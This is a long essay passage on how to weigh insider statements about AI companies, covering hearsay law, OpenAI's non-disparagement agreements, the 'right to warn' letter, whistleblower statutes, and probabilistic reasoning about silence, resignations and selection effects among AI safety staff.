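American evidence law also treats the harm a statement could do to its speaker as a sign of sincerity. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers to prove that the statement is true, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable, for instance because he has died or refuses to testify. The statement must have been so contrary to his financial or property interests,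 or so likely to expose him to a lawsuit or prosecution, that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it to be true. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs corroboration.

If a safety manager wrote to a friend, "I approved the model knowing that we had skipped the biological weapons tests", and then died, a court might well admit the sentence as evidence, because it could have got the manager sued.

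Most resignation statements would fail this test. The people who make them can usually testify, and Coxon and Kokotajlo both have. The test also requires the statement itself to endanger the speaker, but a typical resignation statement blames the company. Coxon's lost shares don't count, because he lost them by leaving. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign fits the test even less, because he asserted nothing about OpenAI's safety by refusing.

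The Supreme Court narrowed the exception further in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in the boot of a man's car. He admitted knowing about it and said it belonged to Fredel Williamson, but refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the rest of the story. People who mix lies with truth are often convincing, and shifting blame can help a suspect. By the same reasoning, a researcher who confesses to having helped build a dangerous system does not make an accusation against the chief executive more reliable.

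Losing friends or standing doesn't count under the federal rule. An early draft included statements that would make the speaker an object of "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", but Congress removed those words because it thought such statements too unreliable. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does count social disgrace under section 1230 of its Evidence Code. That section also requires the speaker to have "sufficient knowledge of the subject", so a California judge would have to consider the speaker's access to the facts as well as what the speaker stood to lose.

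Some insider statements come closer to meeting the rule than a typical resignation statement does. Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving AI models would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares if governments adopted it. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger's reply to Coxon included the sentence "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That sentence would not meet the rule in court, because Hubinger is available to testify and the remark exposes him to no obvious liability. Investors might take it as a sign of how powerful Anthropic's products will become. But lawmakers don't have to follow the rules of evidence, and they have good reason to take the sentence seriously, because Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and it would have been easier for him to say that the work was going well.

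## Confidentiality: what former staff may say, and what their silence shows

A sincere and well-placed witness may still have promised not to talk. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, neither criticised the company at first. Sutskever wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote only "I resigned", and took several days to explain why. Others who had left OpenAI's safety and policy teams said nothing, and *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) gave a reason for their silence.

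### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, saw the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It included a non-disclosure provision, which is ordinary in Silicon Valley, and a lifelong non-disparagement provision. Employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach of it.

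The secrecy term did more to mislead outsiders than the threat to equity, which got most of the attention. If a former safety researcher tells a reporter, "I signed something, so I can't discuss that," the reporter learns that the researcher isn't silent simply because they are content. OpenAI's agreement prohibited even that reply, so a reporter would hear the same "no comment" from people who had no complaints and people who had agreed not to voice them.

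OpenAI told Piper that people who refused to sign would keep their vested equity. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day, 18 May, Sam Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. In a post that Pixel Envy reproduces, he wrote that he had not known about it.

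Documents that Vox published four days later made this harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, and under those papers a former employee who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose vested shares. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, since chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers. But OpenAI was also pressing people to sign in the spring of 2024. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and a representative told one employee who asked for more time that not signing "could impact your equity". When another employee consulted a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his shares and threatened to bar him from selling them instead. OpenAI was a private company whose staff could usually sell shares only at sales it organised, so a ban would have kept him from turning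 his shares into money.

Somebody at OpenAI wrote those messages, so the clause had not simply been forgotten. How much Altman knew is still in dispute. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge", according to Fortune (2025). Markov could know what Altman told staff, but he presumably had to infer what Altman had known. He was also working for a competitor, Anthropic, by the time of the filing.

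Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former employees that their vested equity was safe whether or not they had signed its exit papers. The company also removed non-disparagement from its standard papers and released most of the people who had already agreed to it. It did not release those whose provision "was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people are more likely to negotiate a mutual clause, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most. Some critics also doubted that a memo was as binding as a new contract.

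American labour law already gave some of these employees protection. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements (IT Brew, 2024). However, the decision did not cover supervisors, so it did not help someone who had run a safety team.

The May 2024 release left ordinary confidentiality obligations in place. Most former employees could now write "OpenAI is reckless" without putting their shares at risk, but they still could not write "the test report of 3 March found that the model could help someone make a nerve agent". They could publish their opinions and forecasts, while many of their observations remained confidential. This makes what they say harder to judge, because the observations are the part that an outsider could check.

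### The right to warn letter

Twelve days after the release, on 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. OpenAI's promises had evidently not made those four feel safe, though the promises were mostly about former employees, and current employees could also lose their jobs.

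The letter argues that, as long as governments do not oversee AI companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise a concern only with the company that may be causing it. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated". In June 2024, for instance, no American law specified how thoroughly a company had to check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a tester who thought the company had done too little had no violation to report.

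The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and do not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
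4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

"Hindering" in the first principle is a well-chosen word because it covers banning employees from selling their shares as well as cancelling them. The fourth principle is more difficult, because an employee who publishes the details of a security hole to warn the public also informs thieves. The signatories partly answered this by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, so a company that disliked the fourth principle could make it much less important by adopting the second. But the letter does not define "adequate" or say who decides when a process has failed, and an employee who expects a catastrophe within a few years may quickly decide that it has.

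OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also said it already had an anonymous hotline. Google did not comment. In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. By then it had already met most of the first principle.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the discussion site LessWrong that some of its past severance agreements contained them. He said that people who had signed such an agreement were free to disclose it, and that the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. That October Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Google DeepMind did less in public. When the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven AI companies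 in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

Whether a company meets the third principle depends on its culture, which is hard to verify from a policy document. Evan Hubinger's public agreement with Jacob Coxon, which Stanciuc reported, is some evidence that Anthropic meets it, though a junior engineer might not feel as free to speak as Hubinger did.

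These commitments do not extend to the fourth principle. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised in 2024 to refrain from punishing employees who give confidential material to the public. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, over a disputed charge of mishandling sensitive information, probably discouraged employees from doing so. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers predicted safety staff would become afraid to raise concerns.

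### The complaint to the SEC

The anonymous whistleblowers who wrote to the head of the SEC in July 2024 alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that employees had to give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate the rule, which applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. The SEC imposed the fine even though it knew of no one the agreements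 had stopped from reporting.

OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Even if both statements are true, they may not answer the complaint, which also concerned agreements people had signed earlier.

Most insider claims depend heavily on who makes them, but the SEC could check this one by obtaining the agreements and reading them, so the whistleblowers' anonymity, motives and seniority hardly mattered. The complaint was also narrow. A company may break securities law by misleading its investors about safety, but usually not by testing a model too briefly, so the rule would not have helped most of the people who signed the letter in June.

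### What the law protects now

Lawmakers have since narrowed the gap that the letter described, though not by as much as the number of laws might suggest.

| Law | What a protected report may be about | Who may receive it | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | A danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The Attorney General, federal authorities, some people inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
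| New York, Labor Law section 740 | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | In force; broadened in 2022 |
| European Union, AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | A breach of the AI Act | The company, authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Protection since August 2026 |
| United States, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a substantial and specific danger | The company, federal agencies and Congress | Proposed |

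California's rule restricts contracts more than its reputation suggests. A frontier developer may not enforce, or even write, an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and pass what they learn from it to their directors, which turns part of the letter's second principle into law. The rule's main weakness is still its narrow definition of a covered employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for that definition.

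New York has the better law, though it wasn't written for AI. Its general whistleblower statute protects reports of danger as well as illegality, and it covers former employees and contractors. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe conduct through a confidential portal, as Laguerre (2026) reported in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*. Workers can use the portal anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

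The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, helps staff less directly. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but adds no separate protection for staff. However, a company that hides such an incident will be breaking the law, so an employee who reports the concealment will be reporting a violation, which whistleblower statutes have always dealt with. Every new legal duty on the companies similarly expands what staff can report as a violation, and the letter's complaint that the risks were unregulated is less true now than it was in 2024.

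The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous, encrypted reports in November 2025, some months before the legal protection against retaliation began. The Whistleblower Directive is the only law in the table that can protect someone who goes to a newspaper. That person must normally have reported to the authorities first and got no adequate response, or have good grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive will be much more useful to a researcher in Paris than to one in San Francisco whose contract is under California law.

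Congress has moved slowly on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after that. Grassley's office has publicised a letter in which 22 groups urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The defense bill was still pending on 17 November, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Any bill not passed when this Congress ends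 in January 2027 will lapse.

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. William Saunders's claim about GPT-4 comes close to fitting this definition. Under the act, he would not have needed to show that OpenAI had broken a law by leaving its model exposed.

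Employers may object that "danger" is too loose a standard, and that staff will disclose secrets because of a disputed theory about superintelligence. Requiring the danger to be "specific" prevents much of this. Federal employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said that the likelihood, timing and nature of the harm all matter. A tester who reported that the company had skipped its biological weapons tests a week before launch would have a good case by that standard. Alex Turner's estimate of a one in three chance of an AI takeover would be a weak basis for protection, because it is a forecast and identifies no particular act or system.

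Except for the European rule, these laws all cover reports to officials, so the most detailed insider evidence will tend to go to people who keep it confidential. Lawmakers can ask for some of it, but newspaper readers will mostly still hear what insiders feel able to say without protection.

### What silence shows

A quiet departure, which people often treat as a sign that nothing was wrong, can be a much weaker sign if the person was not free to speak.

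Suppose that departing staff are free to speak and would notice any serious safety problem at their AI company. If there is a problem, 80% of them say nothing, because most people dislike public fights. If there isn't, 95% say nothing. One person's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which is weak evidence that the company has no serious problem. If 20 people leave and none of them speaks, the ratios multiply to about 0.03. Someone who initially thought a serious problem was 50% likely should now put the chance at about 3%.

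Now suppose that everyone who leaves has signed an agreement like OpenAI's, so that 98% stay silent if there is a problem and 99% if there isn't. The likelihood ratio for each silence is about 0.99, and 20 of these multiply to 0.82. The same listener's estimate that there is a problem should fall only from 50% to 45%.

The calculation treats the 20 decisions as independent, which overstates how much silence shows in the first case. Former colleagues talk to each other, and a person who sees 19 others keep quiet may decide to do the same. Still, before May 2024 outsiders could not tell which case applied, because the secrecy term hid the agreements. Anyone reassured by the absence of complaints from former OpenAI staff was probably using something like the first calculation when the second was correct.

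Consistent with this, former employees published the open letter and Saunders testified to the Senate within four months of the release. The release doesn't fully explain this, because Sutskever and Leike had just resigned and reporters were suddenly interested in OpenAI's safety work. Some people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, had also refused to sign and had spoken before the release.

Praise from former staff who have signed a non-disparagement agreement is no better evidence about the company than their silence, because the agreement blocks only criticism. Sutskever's farewell post shows how little praise can reveal, whether or not he had signed one. Someone who had read only the post would not have guessed that he had written the 52-page memo about Altman.

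Silence from most former OpenAI staff has been stronger evidence since May 2024 than it was before, but it is still weak. People keep quiet for many reasons besides contracts. They may want another job in a small industry, want to avoid hurting friends who still work at the company, or own shares that would lose value if people believed their criticism. Many have nothing interesting to report.

### Vague accusations

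A former tester might say that her company "cut corners" but give no details. Her statement alone doesn't show whether she knows that the company cancelled a particular test and has promised not to reveal it, or has only picked up a general feeling from colleagues.

A former employee's vagueness should count against her only to the extent that she was free to be specific. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that she has facts and that she has none. If she has none and is honest, she will certainly be vague. If she has facts but is bound by a strict confidentiality agreement, there may be a 90% chance that she stays vague. A vague statement should then lower the listener's confidence that she has facts only slightly, from 50% to 47%. If she were free to talk, and people with facts gave details 80% of the time, the same statement should lower it to 17%.

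A confidentiality agreement can explain why a former employee offers no evidence, but it doesn't make her accusation better supported. Platformer was therefore right to notice how few specific allegations came with the "right to warn" letter, though that didn't show that the signatories had none to make. A confidentiality agreement also doesn't prove that a company has something to hide, as some supporters of whistleblowers assume, because companies ask nearly everyone to sign one, including people who never learn anything scandalous.

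Vague statements sometimes conceal specific allegations and sometimes do not. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, it said that he had not been consistently candid and refused to elaborate, and many people concluded that it had no real case. Lawsuits later revealed the specific allegations in Sutskever's memo, which showed that the board had been withholding something, whether or not the allegations were fair. Coxon's posts about Anthropic were also vague, but he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety, so by his own account no contract was preventing him from disclosing evidence that it had.

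### The facts that favour the company

Confidentiality can also make a true account unfair. The tester whose team asked for six weeks and got nine days may also know that a second team had already spent two months testing the model, or that the company had agreed to release it only to a few hundred customers. Those facts would change most people's opinion of the nine days, but they may be just as confidential.

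A former employee may leave out reassuring facts without being dishonest. If she is willing to break her confidentiality agreement, she will do so to disclose the fact that alarms her, since she gains nothing by risking a lawsuit to reassure people. Whistleblower laws also favor alarming disclosures. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a catastrophic danger, but not a colleague who wants to publish test results showing that the company had the danger under control. This is reasonable, because the company can publish those results whenever it likes, but listeners should not expect insiders' disclosures to give a balanced picture.

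And the insider will never have seen some of the favourable facts. Turner's account of Google's Pentagon contract is detailed, but Google's lawyers could have reviewed his objections without telling him.

### How to tell a contract from a lack of facts

A former employee who gives few details may be bound by a contract or may have no facts to give. The way to tell is to change the listener or the subject and see whether the account becomes more specific, because a contract restricts only what a person says to particular listeners about particular subjects.

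The easiest step is to ask what the person signed. Some former OpenAI employees have volunteered that they have no non-disparagement obligation. Users of LessWrong have suggested that people post a dated notice saying they have signed no secret agreements, and take it down if they ever sign one. A person who is free to speak and still offers only generalities deserves less benefit of the doubt.

An interviewer can ask a former employee about things that are unlikely to be secret, such as when the events happened, what their job was at the time, whether they saw the events themselves, whether they raised them with a manager, and whether there is a document, even if they can't describe its contents. Someone who is holding back because of a contract will usually be precise about these things and vague about the central technical details, while someone with only an impression will tend to be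 vague about all of them. A liar could invent precise answers, but an investigator could check every date and job title.

A better test is to see whether the person says more to a different listener. A committee can offer a closed session, or issue a subpoena so that the witness is not choosing to break a promise. An attorney general can take a confidential report. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets a person disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. If the tester who said "cut corners" in public names the cancelled test in private, the contract was the reason for her vagueness. If she says only "cut corners" again, she probably has little more to tell, although she may also be following cautious legal advice or fear losing her career.

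The public usually can't learn what a witness says behind closed doors, but it can learn whether the witness was offered the chance to testify that way and whether they accepted. When Helen Toner mentioned her confidentiality obligations at the September 2024 hearing, nobody asked her in that session whether she could say more in private. The audience would have learned something from her answer even if the details had stayed secret.

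Finally, someone can ask the company to lift the restriction. The secrets belong to the company, so it can let a former employee discuss one subject, such as the testing of one model between two dates. Senators could have asked Altman to let Saunders discuss the security of GPT-4. A company may have good reasons to refuse, including the privacy of other staff and the danger of describing a security hole that is still open, but few of them apply to a closed session with officials who routinely handle secrets. If the company refuses even that, its former employee's vagueness is much easier to excuse. Agreeing would also let the company put the second team's two months of testing on the record.

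## Selection: who joins, who leaves and who is heard

An insider who tells a committee everything in a closed session is still one person from a company of hundreds or thousands, and the committee didn't pick her at random. She had to want a job at the company and get it, then leave or fall out with her managers, then decide to speak, and then catch the attention of a reporter or a senator. People with some opinions are more likely than others to get through each of these four steps, so the insiders the public hears may differ systematically from those it doesn't. This selection effect can mislead lawmakers even when every witness is honest, well placed and free to talk.

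### Four filters

Selection begins with hiring. Companies that say they are building superintelligence attract people who already think it is possible, and some of them apply because the idea frightens them.

The second stage of selection is leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which deprives it of its best critics. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 staff are alarmed about its safety work. Over two years, half of them leave, along with a tenth of the other 700. Alarmed staff now make up 150 of the remaining 780, or 19% instead of 30%. A poll of the remaining staff would suggest that the company had improved, even though only the makeup of its staff had changed.

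Alarmed people don't always leave. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, Jacob Coxon gave different reasons why people stay at OpenAI and Anthropic, his former employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel locked in a race. If he is right, two researchers at Anthropic may be equally afraid, but the one who accepts the argument about the race stays and the other leaves.

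Contracts and money affect who speaks, which is the third filter. At the fourth, committees and newsrooms choose among the few who spoke, and each choice makes the next one easier. Gizmodo noted that Coxon posted his statement on a Tuesday and had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday. Wikipedia requires significant coverage by independent sources, so the news stories justified the article, and the article then helped the next producer looking for a guest.

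### What a resignation shows about a company

A simple model shows how much the first three filters matter. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 staff, of whom 30% are alarmed if it handles safety badly and 3% are alarmed even if it handles safety well, since any large workforce includes some unusually worried people. In both cases, 5% of the alarmed staff resign with a public statement. The expected number of these resignations is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 1.5 at the well-run company and 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 15 at the badly run one.

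If people decide separately, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of exactly n resignations when the expected number is m:

P(n) = mⁿ e⁻ᵐ / n!

The likelihood ratios below show how strongly each piece of news points to a badly run company.

| What the listener knows | Chance if well run | Chance if badly run | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
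| At least one person resigned publicly | 78% | Nearly 100% | 1.3 |
| At least five did | 1.9% | 99.9% | 54 |
| Exactly one did | 33% | 0.0005% | 0.00001 |
| Exactly five did | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.14 |

A listener who knows only that somebody has resigned has learned very little, because the well-run company would usually lose someone too. If she first thought it 50% likely that the company is badly run, she should now think it 56% likely. If she learns that at least five people have resigned, she should think it 98% likely.

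The last two rows are less intuitive. If the listener knows that exactly one person has resigned publicly, she should be reassured, because a badly run company would have lost about 15. An exact count of five still points to a well-run company, and only counts of six or more point to a badly run one. "At least five" is strong evidence of a badly run company because it includes ten, fifteen and twenty. Reporters who cover a resignation could therefore help their readers a good deal by adding how many other people have resigned publicly and how large the staff is.

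These figures depend heavily on how freely people speak. If a harsh contract reduced the share of alarmed staff who resign publicly from 5% to 0.1%, the expected numbers of public resignations would fall to 0.03 and 0.3. Hearing of at least one would then have a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 1.3. So criticism from someone who left OpenAI when its exit agreements still put people's shares at risk was stronger evidence than the same criticism from an otherwise identical person leaving today. Real resignations also aren't independent. One person's success can encourage others, and five departures in the week after a famous one may have a single cause.

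The model depends most on the gap between 3% and 30%. If the company hires so many people with existing fears that 30% are alarmed however it behaves, the expected number is 15 in both cases. Every likelihood ratio in the table then becomes 1, and fifteen resignations are evidence only of whom the company hires. Even if only 25% arrive alarmed, and 3% or 30% of the rest become alarmed at work, the expected numbers are about 14 and 24, so five or more resignations are almost certain whether or not the company is well run.

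Fear of AI is different from alarm about an employer, but the model treats them as the same. Hiring can explain why a departing researcher expects catastrophe, but not why Jan Leike complained that his team was short of computing power.

### Fears that came before the job

Anthropic probably comes closest to the troublesome case. Many of its staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. One branch, longtermism, holds that most of what matters lies in the far future, which makes preventing human extinction extremely important.

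*Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, lists some of the ties between the company and the movement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, while Amodei and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Amanda Askell was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to give away part of one's income. When the essay was written, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was one of the trustees who can exercise significant control over the company. According to the essay, many early and senior employees also identify as effective altruists or have worked for the movement's organisations.

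The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, formed his views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes his move from the funder, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In 2021 he had published a long report that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised this to more than 10%. If he resigned tomorrow and repeated that estimate, it shouldn't count as news from inside Anthropic, though an estimate of 60% would be a reason to ask what he had seen there.

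Few employees have left such a record, but the same reasoning applies to companies. If Coxon is right that the stakes are better understood at Anthropic than at OpenAI, a resignation over extinction risk is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it would be against OpenAI, because more of Anthropic's staff would have been worried anyway. Conversely, an employee who joined Anthropic expecting carelessness and came away impressed would be a better witness for the company than someone who had never worried.

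### Witnesses from one circle

The thirteen people who signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024 may not be independent witnesses. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, where they could have learned about the same events from the same colleagues. People who work on AI safety also tend to read the same forums and attend the same conferences, and whoever organises a letter naturally asks acquaintances first.

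Statisticians have a formula for how much repeated information is worth when its errors are correlated. If n people each give an estimate, and r is the correlation between their errors, the group is worth about as much as this number of independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If thirteen estimates are uncorrelated, they count as thirteen independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2 they count as 3.8, and with 0.5 as 1.9. Adding signatures hardly raises that last number. Even the 1,100 employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development would count as only two independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI researchers, and 0.5 is only an illustration, but it could plausibly be high for forecasts of extinction, because most of the people who make them learned the subject from the same few arguments.

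The formula suits forecasts and appraisals much better than observations. If one signatory saw managers cancel a test in March and another saw a security lapse in June, they are witnesses to two separate events, however closely they are connected. A committee that calls several insiders should therefore find out how each one learned of an event. It would also benefit from including someone who joined with no particular fear of AI and became worried about it while working there.

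### The dispute over Coxon's background

Coxon's critics argued that he had formed his views outside work, and that other people had arranged for the public to hear them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI and has spent decades trying to build it, argued the first point most fully. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) wrote that he had at first more or less believed the story. He accepted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and praised his technical ability, citing his silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and his mathematics degree from Cambridge.

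The order of events bothers Goertzel, who concludes that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who brought his politics with him into the industry and chose his moment to go public. In 2021, before he had worked on a frontier model, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a "college of political technology" in London that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for people working on the long-term future. The foundation behind the programme, Good Ventures, belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are also the main donors to Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He joined OpenAI in 2023. The effective altruist careers service, 80,000 Hours, had for years been advising bright young people to take jobs at such companies and change them from within.

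The fellowship is weak evidence for this, because fellows at a college don't necessarily share the beliefs of its donors. The scholarship is better evidence, since people who apply for money to work on the long-term future have usually thought about what threatens it. But the figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and Goertzel himself calls it "online gossip", because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public. Coxon could settle the matter by saying whether he received the money and what he thought about AI at the time.

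If Coxon did receive the scholarship in 2022 and was already frightened, he belongs with the people who arrive alarmed, and his resignation is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic than that of someone frightened by the work itself. Goertzel is right about this, and right that much of the coverage left it out. But his evidence doesn't show that Coxon is dishonest, and the scholarship has no bearing on whether Anthropic's staff check AI-written code in 2026.

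Goertzel writes that Coxon "invades" the industry, which is also hard to square with Anthropic's history. Goertzel mentions that Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, so the same circle helped to finance both Anthropic and, apparently, its critic. This makes it harder to present Coxon as the agent of a movement hostile to his employer. It also makes his agreement with his former colleagues less impressive than agreement between strangers.

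### Publicity and money on both sides

The online publication Pirate Wires made the second charge in a report that it summarised on X on 24 September 2026. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that the public relations firm DEY., which represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source, who the post says had direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The post includes no response from Coxon or DEY.

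If DEY. did book Coxon's interviews, it matters when the firm started. Someone who receives hundreds of requests overnight may well need help, and Coxon could have truthfully denied having outside help on the first day and accepted it on the third. The claim about Soares is more serious because it implies that the firm knew in advance when Coxon would speak, but it rests on one anonymous source. Lambert had already guessed that Coxon told safety groups about his plan, and saw nothing sinister in that.

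If the denial was false, that would be a good reason to trust Coxon less where his word is the only evidence, as with the fears he says executives express in private. It would matter much less for his claim that AI's builders fear it could kill everyone, because several of them, including Anthropic's alignment lead, have confirmed this in their own names. Although a publicist can improve a person's chances at the fourth filter, that wouldn't explain why these builders agree with him.

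Obsolete dismisses the idea that Coxon's reach came from an astroturf campaign, a paid effort made to look spontaneous. It argues that if money could buy more than 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good answer to people who think the whole reaction was fake, but it doesn't address the report in Pirate Wires, whose sources described something smaller and quite ordinary.

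The industry's allies also spend money to influence what the public hears. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Obsolete reports that someone offered the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote a pro-industry message. She wrote a news story about the offer, so it is no reason to suspect her criticism of Coxon's vagueness.

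A stranger case came to light about a month before Coxon resigned. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes an investigation by Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies and publishes Model Republic. Johnston examined the code of a news site and found that AI had written almost all of its articles. He could also recreate the form for ordering one. He connected the site most directly to the public relations agency Novus Public Affairs, which lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory has connections with Leading the Future.

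Johnston's evidence about the articles is strong, because anyone with the code could repeat the check. The evidence of a link to the super PAC is much weaker, because the link runs through two other firms and a client's connections don't show who ordered the work. The site's exposure in early August also doesn't show who was behind the attacks on Coxon in September. The Midas Project has a side in this argument too, and critics with backers of their own deserve as much skepticism as a reader applies to Coxon because of DEY.

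### People who stayed

Current employees provide a check on the second filter, who leaves, because they have stayed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to Coxon's posts the next day. According to Stanciuc, he wrote "Jacob is correct here" and confirmed that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone. He also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

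Hubinger therefore agreed with Coxon about the danger, but may not have agreed with him about the company. Coxon had written that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. Hubinger's sentence is compatible with that, since a person can try his best and still act irresponsibly, but it reads more like a defence. Judging by their posts, the two men could make similar forecasts and still disagree about whether a decent person should work at Anthropic. A listener would misread both of them by assuming that employees leave because they are frightened and stay because they are calm.

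Other staff also agreed with Coxon. paddo reports that colleagues called his posts "broadly accurate", and that Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", before publishing a plan to keep building. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* collects similar statements from Samuel Marks of Anthropic and from Jakub Pachocki and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. These people hold different jobs at two competing companies, which makes them better witnesses than members of a single team would be, but they still belong to a small profession. Hubinger, for instance, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic, so his fear didn't begin at Anthropic either.

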